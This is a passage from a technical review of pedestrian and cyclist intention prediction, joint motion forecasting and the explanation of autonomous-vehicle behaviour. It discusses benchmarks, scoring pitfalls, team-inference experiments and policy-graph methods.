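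Wu, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESIA*, use images of the pedestrian and the street, the pedestrian's position and the car's speed. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) combines paths with a graph of the scene. Two other recent models, MFT in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) and ADAPT in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026), also fuse several kinds of input. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

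| Model | JAAD, behaviour subset | JAAD, everyone | PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFT (2025) | 74 | 93 | 90 |
| ESIA (2026) | 73 | 88 | 92 |
| ADAPT (2026) | 74 | 91 | 92 |
| TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | – | 89 | 93 |

The two JAAD columns differ mostly because they cover different people. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) explains that the behaviour subset consists mainly of people who are crossing or about to cross, and that the full set adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing. Those people are easy to classify correctly. In Rasouli and Kotseruba's test samples from JAAD, 82 per cent are of people who don't cross, so a program that never predicted a crossing would score 82 per cent. It would score 72 per cent on PIE.

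The speed of the recording car helps even more. Rasouli and Kotseruba sorted their 4,458 PIE test samples by this speed. When the car was stationary, the pedestrian crossed in 792 of 1,002 samples, and when it was going faster than 30 km/h, the pedestrian crossed in 25 of 692. A rule that predicts crossing whenever the car is stationary, and never otherwise, would be right 85 per cent of the time without any information about the pedestrian. The four trained models in the same experiment were right 83 to 89 per cent of the time.

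This is a problem when such a model is used in an ego vehicle. In the recordings, a human driver had often stopped at a red light or seen that someone was about to cross, so the car's speed partly reflects the driver's judgement. An ego vehicle has to make that judgement itself. If it treats its own failure to brake as evidence that nobody will cross, it makes the error that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warned about in robot assistants.

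The PedCMT model scores 93 per cent on PIE in Wu and colleagues' comparison, using only the pedestrian's position in the image and the car's speed, without the person's face or posture. *Traffic-Aware Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) includes traffic signs among its inputs and reports 85 per cent on PIE, against 79 per cent for the original PIE model.

Predicting what observers thought the pedestrian wanted is much harder. Rasouli and Kotseruba retrained the same four models to sort pedestrians into those who want to cross, those who don't and unclear cases. The models were right 70 to 76 per cent of the time, but always answering "wants to cross" would have scored 75 per cent. Accuracy averaged over the three classes, so that the most common one doesn't dominate, was 41 to 45 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

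They also trained one of the models on both tasks at once. It got both answers right for 63 per cent of the samples, only the action right for 23 per cent, and only the intention right for 11 per cent, so the two predictions aren't interchangeable. Many of the errors involved standing pedestrians, whose movement reveals little. Models that used images of the person were better at predicting intention, while the best model for predicting crossing relied on movement and speed.

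The predictions for a single pedestrian also switched back and forth. When Rasouli and Kotseruba counted an intention as correct only if the model gave the same right answer throughout the pedestrian's track, accuracy fell to between 55 and 67 per cent. A planner that acted on each change could brake, release the brakes and brake again for a person who never moved.

On PSI, where every encounter is a potential conflict, Jing and colleagues' own model reached 60 per cent. Giving less weight to cases on which annotators disagreed raised this to 62 per cent, and training the model to produce the annotators' reasons raised it to 63. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) presents a more recent model. For people who cross, its F1 score, which penalises both missed crossings and false alarms, is 0.89 on the first version of PSI and 0.78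 on the harder second version.

### Cyclists

JAAD, PIE and PSI label the intentions of pedestrians. A model trained on them would predict cyclists' intentions poorly. Cyclists are usually on the road already, so it is more often useful to predict whether they will turn, pull out or stop than whether they will enter the road.

A cyclist about to turn across traffic may look over a shoulder, put out an arm and move towards the middle of the lane. Each of these cues has other explanations. The cyclist may look back and then decide to wait, or move out only to avoid a parked car's door. The cues are more informative when combined with the road layout. *Context-Based Path Prediction for Targets with Switching Dynamics* (Kooij, Flohr and colleagues, 2019) models a cyclist who either rides straight on or turns at a junction, and uses a raised arm and the distance to the junction to estimate when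 the riding pattern will switch.

Many cyclists don't signal. In *Reading cyclist intentions*, Westerhuis and De Waard (2017) showed people videos of a cyclist approaching a junction, stopped each video just before any turn began, and asked which way the cyclist would go. People found this very hard to predict, although their accuracy was related to the cyclist's head movements and speed. A program probably shouldn't assign a cyclist a single goal with high confidence at that point.

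LOKI includes cyclists, but Girase and colleagues report results only for pedestrians and for vehicles as a whole. Its labels would also come too late for this purpose. A cyclist riding at 18 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.8 seconds, so LOKI would label the cyclist as intending to turn only in the last 4 metres before the turn. Until then the label would be "moving", however clear the cyclist's arm signal was.

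### People who travel together

Kotseruba and colleagues noted early on that JAAD contains people walking in groups, and that parents with children may walk more slowly and carefully. Yet labels for individuals are far more developed than labels for who is walking together. *Action and intention recognition of pedestrians in urban traffic* (2018) reports that JAAD's annotators drew boxes around whole groups where they had difficulty telling individuals apart. Such a box indicates a crowded image, and the people in it may be strangers.

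*Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) comes closer to labelling joint action. Five professional annotators reviewed the PIE videos and gave reasons for each pedestrian's intention, with a reported agreement of 0.98. Their options included waiting to cross with a neighbouring pedestrian and waiting to cross with a group. These labels could help a car learn to recognise a pair before anyone moves. But they are still observers' judgements, and two people may wait side by side for the same gap in traffic without either caring whether the other crosses.

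Cameras above a street make groups easier to study because they show distances and directions that a dashboard camera distorts. In *Who Are You with and Where Are You Going?*, Yamaguchi, Berg and colleagues (2011) used such footage to estimate which pedestrians belonged together and where each was heading, then used both estimates to predict where they would walk next. This is closer to joint goal recognition than most work with car cameras, but a car seldom has a view from above.

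ESIA works from the car's view. It links pedestrians who are close together and facing the same way, as well as the nearest two people from the groups facing left and right. For each linked pair, a network estimates the probability that both will cross, that neither will, or that they will differ. ESIA then picks the combination of actions with the lowest total cost:

cost = α × (individual costs) + β × (pair costs) + γ × (costs from the surroundings)

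Each cost is the negative logarithm of a probability, so less likely actions have higher costs. Suppose the network gives a parent an 80 per cent chance of crossing and a child 40 per cent. For the pair, it gives a 70 per cent chance that both cross, 20 per cent that neither does and 10 per cent that only one does. These probabilities are invented, but the weights α and β in the table are those Wu and colleagues used for each dataset. The sums leave out the surroundings and some small penalties for contradictions.

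| What happens | Cost with JAAD weights | Cost with PIE weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both cross | 6.3 | **3.4** |
| Only the parent crosses | **5.5** | 5.5 |
| Neither crosses | 12.4 | 7.9 |
| Only the child crosses | 15.0 | 10.0 |

With the PIE weights, the model predicts that both will cross, because the pair estimate overrides the child's low individual probability. With the JAAD weights, the same evidence leads it to predict that the child will stay at the kerb, because the individual estimates count for about five times as much relative to the pair estimate. A single setting for a whole dataset has to be a compromise, since it applies equally to a parent with a child and to two strangers standing close together.

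Linking people seems to help, since ESIA's scores fell by an average of 6.4 per cent when Wu and colleagues removed the pair costs. They note that scenes with several pedestrians are relatively uncommon in the data, so an average over everyone may understate the benefit in scenes with pairs. However, tests on JAAD and PIE would not show whether the same method works for cyclists riding together, such as Butterfill's two sisters on the way to school.

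### Scoring two forecasts together

Vehicle researchers have put more effort into forecasting several road users at once. Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* that forecasts that are plausible individually may conflict when combined. An unsuitable scoring rule can hide such conflicts.

Suppose that car A wants to turn across the path of car B, and either could go first. In the recording, A goes and B waits. For each car, going and waiting lead to positions 20 metres apart. One forecaster predicts two possible futures, "both go", which is a crash, and "both wait", which is a standoff. Another forecaster predicts "A goes, B waits" and "B goes, A waits".

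Researchers often score the best of several guesses, because the future is uncertain and one guess would be unfair. If they pick the best guess for each car separately, they take A's path from "both go" and B's path from "both wait". Both paths are perfect, so the first forecaster gets full marks without having predicted anything that happened. A joint score has to take both paths from the same future:

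| Futures on offer | Average error, best guess for each car | Average error, best future for both |
|---|---|---|
| Both go; both wait | 0 m | 10 m |
| A goes and B waits; B goes and A waits | 0 m | 0 m |

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The dataset uses joint scores for its interactive split, a set of scenes in which two road users affect each other. A forecaster receives one second of movement and may submit six joint futures for the next eight seconds. The result is a miss unless at least one of those futures places both road users close enough to where they actually went. A separate measure counts predicted overlaps between road users, which would be collisions in reality.

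A forecaster can get a good joint score even if five of its six futures are wrong, because it is scored on including the right combination. A planner also needs the probability of each combination. The Waymo benchmark partly covers this with another measure that takes the forecaster's confidence into account.

### M2I, MotionLM and later forecasters

*M2I* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2022) forecasts the paths of two road users jointly by giving them different roles. The *influencer* acts without regard to the other road user, and the *reactor* responds to the influencer. M2I first predicts which road user has which role, then forecasts six paths for the influencer alone and, for each of those, six paths for the reactor. It keeps the six most probable of the 36 combinations. In the two-car example, if A is the influencer and its forecast path goes through the junction, M2I forecasts that B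 will wait.

The roles in the training data are assigned in hindsight. If the paths of two road users, A and B, pass close to each other and A reaches the meeting point first, A counts as the influencer. That is reasonable when B brakes for A and A would have gone anyway. It is less convincing when A went first only because B had already slowed down to let it through, since B then made the decision.

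Sun and colleagues acknowledge that M2I fails when two road users influence each other. Two drivers may creep forward at a junction, each watching whether the other stops, or a parent and child may glance at each other and set off together. Each path depends on the other, so forecasting one first leaves out the interaction that determines both.

MotionLM (Seff, Cera and colleagues at Waymo, 2023) dropped the fixed roles. It divides each path into half-second steps and chooses each step from a fixed vocabulary of small movements, somewhat as a language model chooses words. Each road user's next step depends on what all the others have just done. If A creeps forward in one step, B can brake in the next, and A can then go. MotionLM repeats this process many times and groups similar results into a handful of joint futures, each with a probability. It ranked first on Waymo's interactive benchmark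 when it appeared.

Within each half-second step, MotionLM samples each road user's movement independently of the others, given everything that has happened so far. Like Albrecht and Stone's formula, it therefore doesn't account for people who have agreed to set off at the same moment. In the first step, the forecast could show one person starting to move while another waits, and later steps would have to bring their movements back into line.

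Another approach is to forecast each road user separately and then check which forecasts fit together. Asamoah and colleagues describe an earlier method, JFP, that gives each pair of road users a compatibility score, which reduced implausible overlaps. *Mode-as-Sequence* addresses the resulting problem of finding a few good combinations among the very many possible ones.

Asamoah and colleagues' forecaster, DSiGAT, predicts the path of every car in a stretch of motorway traffic and whether each will keep its lane, move left or move right. During training, it is penalised for predicting paths that conflict. On recordings from two American motorways, DSiGAT identified the manoeuvre correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Its path errors were up to 53 per cent lower than those of the strongest competing method, and its predictions contained fewer collisions. DSiGAT differs from its competitors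 in several ways, so these gains don't isolate the effect of forecasting the cars' paths jointly.

Experiments that remove only the interaction between road users give mixed results. In LOKI, passing information between road users in a graph of the scene reduced the average error by about 3 per cent when the forecaster had 20 guesses. *INTENT* (Tang and Ma, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which leading forecasters did almost as well without their interaction features. It therefore proposes a simpler model that uses only each road user's own path and sorts intentions into straight, left, right and static.

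The two-car example suggests that the small differences may reflect the scoring more than how much people on a street affect one another. Tang and Ma note that forecasters of this kind usually make about 20 guesses, and researchers keep the one closest to the truth. If they pick that guess separately for each road user, a forecaster that tracks which guesses belong together will score little better than one that doesn't.

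Even with better scoring, an accurate forecast may not lead to better driving, because cars in a recording don't respond to the ego vehicle's plans. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 400 publications on systems in which vehicles share information and coordinate, and finds that evaluation still takes place mostly in simulation, on curated benchmarks and offline.

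### Why people move together

A joint forecaster learns which people's movements tend to occur together, which can happen for many reasons. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, five pedestrians cross from opposite sides of the road. ESIA gives every linked pair among them a consistency score above 0.85, which Wu and colleagues describe as collective crossing. The prediction was correct, but people who set off from opposite kerbs are unlikely to be companions. More likely, they all had the same signal or saw the same car stop.

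The reason matters when one person does something unexpected. Take two strangers at a crossing where the light is green half the time. Each has a 95 per cent chance of crossing on green and a 5 per cent chance on red, whatever the other does. A forecaster that can't see the light will learn this table:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both cross | 45% |
| Neither crosses | 45% |
| Only the first crosses | 5% |
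| Only the second crosses | 5% |

A parent and child at a crossing with no light could produce the same table. If the first person stays put, the forecaster will lower the second person's chance of crossing from 50 to about 10 per cent. That is right for the child, but a stranger with a green light still has a 95 per cent chance of crossing. An ego vehicle relying on the forecast would therefore expect the crossing to be clear when the stranger was stepping into it.

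Giving the forecaster the state of the light would correct this mistake, but it wouldn't help when the pedestrians are responding to a gap in traffic that only they can see, or to a bus they both hope to catch. Mutual avoidance produces the opposite pattern, in which one road user goes and the other waits, but two friends walking through a narrow gap one after the other produce it too. Neither pattern alone shows whether the people share a goal.

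Recordings are most informative about this when something separates people who had been moving together. For example, one of two pedestrians might turn back for a dropped glove while the other either waits or carries on. Such moments are rare, and a dataset of 196 encounters, or even 1,842 pedestrians, probably contains only a few.

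## Experiments with people: how observers attribute goals and teams

In an experiment, researchers can decide who breaks away from whom and ask people how they interpret it, rather than waiting for it to happen at a real crossing. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) showed people animations of hunters chasing prey and compared their answers with a model of how observers infer who is cooperating with whom.

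### Building a team out of three operations

The model extends inverse planning to groups. It treats a scene as a game in which every agent has its own rewards, and it assembles possible explanations of an agent's behaviour from three operations:

- *Best response* takes a game with one player and finds the plan that earns that player the most.
- *Joint planning* takes a game with several players and imagines a single "team-agent" controlling all of them. It finds the plan with the highest total reward, and each member carries out their own part.
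- *Replace* turns players into scenery. It takes a game and a plan for some of the players, and returns a smaller game in which those players just follow that plan.

The result of one operation can feed into the next. With the parent, the child and the oncoming driver, the process starts with a rough guess about what the driver will do, such as coast towards the crossing. *Replace* makes the driver part of the environment, leaving a two-player game, and joint planning finds the best way for the parent and child to cross together. *Replace* then makes the pair part of the environment, and best response finds that the driver should brake, so this explanation treats the driver as adjusting to the team but not belonging to it.

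Shum and colleagues call these nested structures *Composable Team Hierarchies*. Without joint planning, they reduce to a standard model in behavioural game theory called *level-K*. A level-1 player best-responds to players who ignore everyone else, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players, and so on. With joint planning, the hierarchies can also represent two agents cooperating to beat a third, or an agent guarding against betrayal by a supposed partner.

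An observer starts with a probability for each hierarchy H and updates it after every move with Bayes' rule:

P(H | moves) ∝ P(H) × P(move 1 | scene, H) × P(move 2 | scene, H) × …

The probability of each move is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the reward the agent can expect after that move if H is correct. As in IGP2, a higher β means the observer expects fewer mistakes.

In this version of the stag hunt, a hare is worth 1 point and a stag 20, split between the hunters who catch it together. Suppose hunter A can go left towards a hare or right towards a stag, and hunter B is already near the stag. If A expects no help, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0. If A and B are planning jointly, going right is worth 20 to the team. With β = 1, and ignoring any delay before the reward, a hunter acting alone would go right with a probability of 27 per cent, while a team member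 would almost certainly do so. An observer who starts with a 50 per cent probability that the two are a team should raise it to 79 per cent after A's first step to the right and to 93 per cent after the second. With β = 5, the first step alone raises it to 99 per cent.

### What observers saw in the stag hunt

The 37 participants watched nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. The hares stay still, but the stags move away from hunters, who have to corner them. At three points in each scene, before anyone had caught anything, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether each pair of hunters was cooperating. In a second experiment with the same scenes, they predicted each hunter's next move.

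People could often identify the teams after a single move, and the model's inferences were similar. Both sets of judgements could also change quickly. In one scene, A seems to follow B towards a stag but then turns back for a hare, and that turn alone reversed both people's judgements and the model's.

The table gives the correlations that *Theory of Minds* reports between the models and people's average answers. The full model weights all the hierarchies by their probability, while the next version uses only the most likely one.

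| What people judged | Full model | Likeliest hierarchy only | Level-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is cooperating | 0.90 | 0.86 | – |
| What each hunter will do next | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

Level-K did much worse because it cannot represent a team. A version that used only the likeliest hierarchy had about the same correlation with people's team judgements, but the typical error rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, because people gave graded ratings and this version did not.

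These figures measure how closely the model agrees with observers, not whether the observers were right. A model that matched people perfectly would make the same attributions, including the mistaken ones. That may be what a passenger wants from an explanation, but a planner needs accurate information about which road users are together to decide whether to brake.

In one scene, people decided sooner than the model that two of the hunters were a team. The model started with equal probabilities for all the hierarchies, and giving cooperative ones a higher starting probability made its answers more like people's. Elsewhere, people were slower and less confident than the model.

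Whether an ego vehicle should also expect cooperation depends on where it is. *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Alam, Dey and colleagues, 2025) cites field observations in which up to 70 per cent of pedestrians in some commercial streets were walking with people they knew. It also notes that many commuters walk alone and end up beside strangers at the crossing. A single starting probability of cooperation would be too low for those commercial streets or too high for crossings used mostly by lone commuters.

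The stag hunt also makes teams unusually easy to see, because going for the stag is pointless without a partner, whereas people can cross a road alone. If reaching the far side is worth 5 points to the parent whether or not the child comes too, the parent is just as likely to step out if the two are a team as if they aren't, so an observer who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that they were a team should still think so. The finding that one move can reveal a team therefore probably won't carry over to ordinary crossings.

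Participants may simply have judged the teams by who was heading for the same place, since cooperating hunters had to converge on the same stag. Shum and colleagues varied the layouts to make such shortcuts less useful, but they acknowledge that all their scenes involved convergence. They propose further tests in which one agent helps another by opening a door or blocking someone's way. A rule based on convergence would miss similar help in traffic, such as a parent standing between a child and the cars.

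The number of possible team structures also grows quickly with the number of agents. Three hunters can divide into teams in only five ways, compared with 4,140 for eight road users, and the hierarchies add different levels of reasoning. Shum and colleagues warn that their computations scale poorly as agents are added. They suggest using visible signs of group membership, such as style of dress, to reduce the number of structures considered, though they note that this could introduce biases. For example, a vehicle might treat two teenagers in the same school uniform as a team even if they have never spoken to each other.

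### Inferring how close two people are

Hunters in the stag hunt either cooperate or don't, whereas people on a street have many kinds of relationship. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, model how observers infer these from what a pair does. If Alice and Bob take bites from the same burrito, most people would guess that they are close friends or a couple. The model treats the two as a single "we-agent", which weighs what it wants against this cost:

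cost = effort + risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here *I* is the pair's intimacy, from 0 to 1, and *risk* is how much the action exposes each person to the other. The exponent γ sets how intimacy reduces the resulting discomfort. Sharing a burrito is strong evidence of intimacy if buying a second one would have been easy, but weak evidence if the food truck had only one left.

In six experiments, 1,554 people read short stories about everyday situations and inferred what a pair wanted, what their surroundings were like or how close they were. The model captured these inferences. Grid games have a weakness, because the experimenter fixes the available actions beforehand. Chen and colleagues avoided this by having a language model suggest what else the pair could have done in each story and rate how much effort and risk each option involved.

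The same reasoning would help with two people standing shoulder to shoulder at a kerb. Suppose that standing so close has a discomfort of 4 for strangers and 0.4 for friends. Moving apart costs nothing when the kerb is empty but has a cost of 5 when it is crowded. With these invented numbers and the same exponential rule as in the stag hunt (β = 1), an observer who starts at 50 per cent would conclude:

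| | Empty kerb | Crowded kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that strangers stand this close | 2% | 73% |
| Chance that friends stand this close | 40% | 99% |
| Probability that these two are friends | 96% | 58% |

A recogniser that used only the distance between people would treat the two kerbs alike.

Chen and colleagues' model assumes that the two people are acting jointly and estimates how close they are. An ego vehicle would also have to determine whether they are acting jointly, using footage from a moving camera rather than a written story that introduces the pair.

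### Two people at one kerb

Experiments in virtual traffic have mostly examined how one pedestrian affects another, which is useful for predicting both. In *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had 50 people cross a virtual street in Amsterdam, first alone and then alongside another participant. Each pair wore headsets in the same large room, saw each other as avatars and physically walked across. The researchers started them four metres apart, partly to avoid encouraging them to behave as a group. An automated car approached at 15 km/h and always gave way.

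The pedestrian farther from the car seemed to rely partly on the nearer one. The farther pedestrian spent less time looking at the car and, before crossing, looked at the other pedestrian for an average of 0.18 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the nearer one. The farther pedestrian also took about 0.2 seconds longer to set off for every extra metre between the two. An ego vehicle that treats a glance at the road as a sign of awareness could misread someone who is relying on a neighbour to look.

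Both people also took shorter paths when they crossed together. That comparison is less reliable because the paired crossings always came last, after participants had seen the car give way 12 times.

In Alam and colleagues' experiment, the second pedestrian mattered much less. Their 50 participants stood at a virtual kerb, 2 to 10 metres from a motionless virtual person, and held down a trigger whenever crossing felt unsafe. Their sense of safety depended mainly on whether the car yielded, and a light bar on the car that signalled yielding made them feel safer still. Participants said the other person's distance had only a modest influence, which depended on whether that person was in view. The two experiments' results may differ because people respond more to what a neighbour does than to the neighbour's presence, although the experiments also measured different things.

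Pedestrians can respond to the people beside them even when they are strangers. *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring* (2024) describes earlier research in which people standing next to the first person to cross tended to go before others who were waiting. Feng and colleagues cite two experiments in which pairs of participants often crossed in the same gap in traffic without being told to.

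Holding back may be better evidence that pedestrians are companions than setting off together. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles*, participants said that they wait longer when they are with friends, to be sure of crossing together. One explained that friends feel a little stupid if they end up on opposite sides of the road. Letting a good gap go by makes little sense for someone alone, just as chasing a stag does. Waiting isn't conclusive evidence, since participants also said that they often wait when strangers are waiting. But someone who starts forward, looks back and stops gives the ego vehicle more information than two people who step off the kerb at the same time.

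When an automated car displays "Walk" to pedestrians, the message doesn't make clear who should walk, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues point out. A child may also read a message meant for a parent. Experiments on such displays still tend to leave out companions. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), for example, tracked pedestrians' eye movements on virtual multi-lane streets but studied only people crossing alone, which it lists as a limitation.

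### Drivers with a shared plan, and drivers watching pedestrians

The clearest sign that a shared plan changes behaviour in traffic comes from drivers. *I'll Show You the Way* compared how 16 people drove in a simulator when following a friend's car and when using navigation. At one right turn where a pedestrian was waiting to cross, 44 per cent of the drivers yielded when using navigation, but none did when following a friend. Their average speed through the turn was 13.2 mph with navigation and 21.7 mph when following a friend.

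These drivers could look selfish when they may only have been trying not to lose someone, like the rear driver in a convoy. But the experiment doesn't show that they had a joint intention in any sense philosophers use. A detective tailing a suspect might drive through the turn in the same way without sharing a plan with the suspect.

There is much less evidence about whether drivers recognise that pedestrians are together. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* cites earlier findings that many drivers fail to yield at marked crossings, especially to small groups. It also cites misjudged intentions as one cause, for example when pedestrians who appear to be waiting suddenly start to cross. But drivers who yield more often to larger groups may be responding only to the size of the obstacle, without recognising that the pedestrians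 are together.

Linked simulators could provide a better test. In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory*, 32 drivers in a car simulator each met a pedestrian walking in another simulator, and both knew the other was a real person. The pedestrian appeared as coloured spheres that followed the person's movements, so drivers could see posture and pace but not facial expressions. Researchers could add a second pedestrian, sometimes a friend of the first and sometimes a stranger, and have one of them turn back halfway. They could then ask drivers what they had expected and compare the answers with what the pedestrians had planned.

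It would matter whether the observers in such a test were driving. The Psychonomic Society's *Watch out, driver! More attention paid to pedestrians facing the road* describes research by Britt, Chau and Sun (2025) in which people paid more attention to roadside pedestrians who faced the road, but only when they were actively driving. People who watch a clip may therefore overlook cues that drivers use. They also have time to study the scene, while a driver would have to act.

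### Explaining a car's behaviour

Clips are a more reasonable choice for studying explanations, because people often ask afterwards why a car did something. For *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, Gyevnar and colleagues made 14 animations, each 5 to 15 seconds long, that show a blue car in traffic from above. They based the scenes partly on those used to test IGP2 and GOFI. In one, the blue car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, and a child follows the ball.

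Each of the 54 participants who wrote explanations watched seven scenes. The researchers told them where the blue car was going and asked four questions about each scene:

- *Descriptive*: what did the car do?
- *Teleological*, or purpose-based: why did it take these actions rather than others to reach its goal?
- *Mechanistic*: how did the scene influence it?
- *Counterfactual*: what changes to the scene would make it act differently?

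The other 382 participants rated answers to the last three questions, 986 in all. The researchers combined the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one measure of quality. The table shows the estimated advantage over counterfactual answers, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Type of question | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
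| Mechanistic | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |

Asking for the car's purpose produced explanations no better than asking what had influenced it. But raters gave higher marks to explanations they thought referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever question the writer was answering. This perception predicted both quality and trust better than any other feature. Explanations that mentioned what other road users did were also rated higher.

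Nearly three quarters of the rated explanations combined at least two of the types, and 38 per cent of the plain descriptions contained phrases about purpose, such as "waited to let" someone cross. The ratings were about the same whether or not the writers had been told that the car was self-driving, as one would expect from Malle's account.

The effect on trust was weak. For this measure, raters reported only how far an explanation let them judge when to trust the car and when not to. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether the explanations actually helped raters make that judgement or predict what the car would do next, and they caution that satisfaction and understanding can diverge.

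The low ratings for counterfactuals also apply mainly to those that change the scene, as the question required, such as "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped." A counterfactual that changes the car's action, such as "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians," conveys the purpose of stopping. In earlier experiments, participants found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than mechanistic ones, but for much simpler systems, such as an app that judges whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving.

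Participants in the study saw only the animation, so they could not check an explanation against the car's reasoning. One of the best-rated explanations, at 4.8 out of 5, was that the blue car had acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe. If a real car had stopped at that crossing because of a sensor fault, an observer could have given the same explanation, and it would have sounded just as good.

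## Tests of explanation methods: what an interpretable planner must expose

Testing whether an explanation of a car's behaviour is true requires comparing it with more than the manoeuvre it explains. Researchers have used recordings of how the vehicle usually behaves, re-run its planner, and edited the reasons that some driving models generate before they act. Most of these tests treat other road users one at a time, which is a problem when the car stopped for a parent and child crossing together.

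### Policy graphs

Anyone with recordings of a vehicle can build a policy graph, even without access to its software. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) added desires and intentions to these graphs, and Montese and colleagues applied the method to driving.

The software first turns each moment of a recording into a simplified state, such as "moving slowly, with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead". It then counts how often the vehicle took each action in each state and which state followed. The counts give P(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a), the probability that s′ comes next. The method assumes that how the vehicle reached the current state doesn't matter.

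A desire consists of a set of states and an action to perform in them. For the desire to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk, the states are those in which the vehicle is moving with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the action is braking or stopping. The intention value I_d(s) is the probability that the vehicle, starting from state s, will reach one of these states and perform the action there. For a starting state outside the set, it is

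I_d(s) = Σ P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) × I_d(s′)

summed over all actions and next states. Inside the set, the software takes the probability of performing the desired action at once and adds the same sum over the other actions.

Suppose a vehicle nearing a crosswalk finds a pedestrian there 60 per cent of the time, and brakes in 90 per cent of those cases. With a pedestrian ahead, its intention value for letting the pedestrian cross is 0.9. One step earlier, it is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

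The user also chooses a threshold, and the software attributes an intention only when the value reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would attribute an intention at both moments in the example, but with 0.6 it would do so only at the later one. A higher threshold makes the attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the driving unexplained.

With a threshold of 0.5, Montese and colleagues could attribute at least one intention to the vehicle 75.7 per cent of the time, and the expected probability that the vehicle would fulfil it was 92.0 per cent. Both figures come from the graph itself, so the second is not a success rate on new drives. Lane keeping, which the vehicle was doing most of the time, accounts for much of both figures. The researchers could attribute an intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0 per cent of the time, with an 83.6 per cent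 probability of fulfilment. When this intention went unfulfilled, the vehicle may have steered around someone, or the pedestrian may have been in another lane.

The desires included bad ones, which could make the method useful to an auditor. The graph attributed an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2 per cent of the time. At night it attributed no intentions about stop signs, which might reflect a weakness in the vehicle's vision, poor labels, or night drives in areas without stop signs. The results also depend heavily on the choice of states. The dataset's map doesn't record the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues treated every light as red, and a vehicle driving through on green looks as if it failed to carry out an intention to stop.

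### Braking for a merging driver

Montese and colleagues closely examined one drive, scene 1084 of the public nuScenes dataset. As the recording vehicle moves into the middle-left lane, another driver cuts in from the far left without signalling, and the recording vehicle brakes almost to a standstill.

Three seconds (six frames) earlier, the intention value for lane keeping in the graph is 0.993. With the vehicle nearly stopped, the highest intention value is 0.589, for changing lanes to the right. To explain an action, the software looks for a desire whose intention value the action might raise. The best explanation it finds for braking is a 20 per cent chance of raising the intention value for changing lanes to the left by 0.008. Accelerating to the right, which the vehicle didn't do, would have had a 20 per cent chance of raising the value for changing lanes to the right by 0.411.

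Montese and colleagues suggest that braking probably served a desire missing from their list, such as avoiding a collision. Because the gain was only 0.008, it would have been better if the software had reported finding no purpose.

Adding collision avoidance to the list would allow a sensible answer about the ego vehicle, but the answer still couldn't include the other driver's goal. The graph represents that driver only by setting "objects nearby" to "yes", as it would for a traffic cone. "Pedestrian nearby" is also a yes-or-no value, so a parent with a child is represented the same way as two strangers or one person alone.

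### Adding other road users

Montese and colleagues have yet to include the desires of other road users, and the size of the graph will make this difficult. Their states have eleven features:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Speed | 4 |
| Steering | 3 |
| Position relative to the lane | 4 |
| Progress along the lane | 5 |
| Action at the next junction | 4 |
| Type of stopping area nearby | 4 |
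| Crosswalk, traffic light, pedestrian, two-wheeler and other objects nearby | 2 each |

Multiplying these gives 122,880 possible states for one vehicle. The 830 drives have about 40 frames each, or roughly 33,000 in total, so the recordings would cover only about a quarter of the states even if none repeated. Describing two vehicles in the same detail would take 122,880² states. That is about 15 billion, or about 455,000 for every recorded frame.

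That is a worst case, because many combinations never occur and two vehicles on the same road would share some features. A designer could also describe the second road user more briefly. For example, the graph could record only whether each of two pedestrians is waiting, stepping out or crossing, and whether they are close together. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations and a total of 2.2 million states, or about 67 per frame. The situations that matter most, such as a child running ahead of a parent, would also be among the rarest.

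More recordings would help, but they wouldn't supply actions that no driver takes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reason about an action it has never observed. If every recorded driver braked for a child in the road, the graph would contain no information about what would have happened if a driver hadn't braked.

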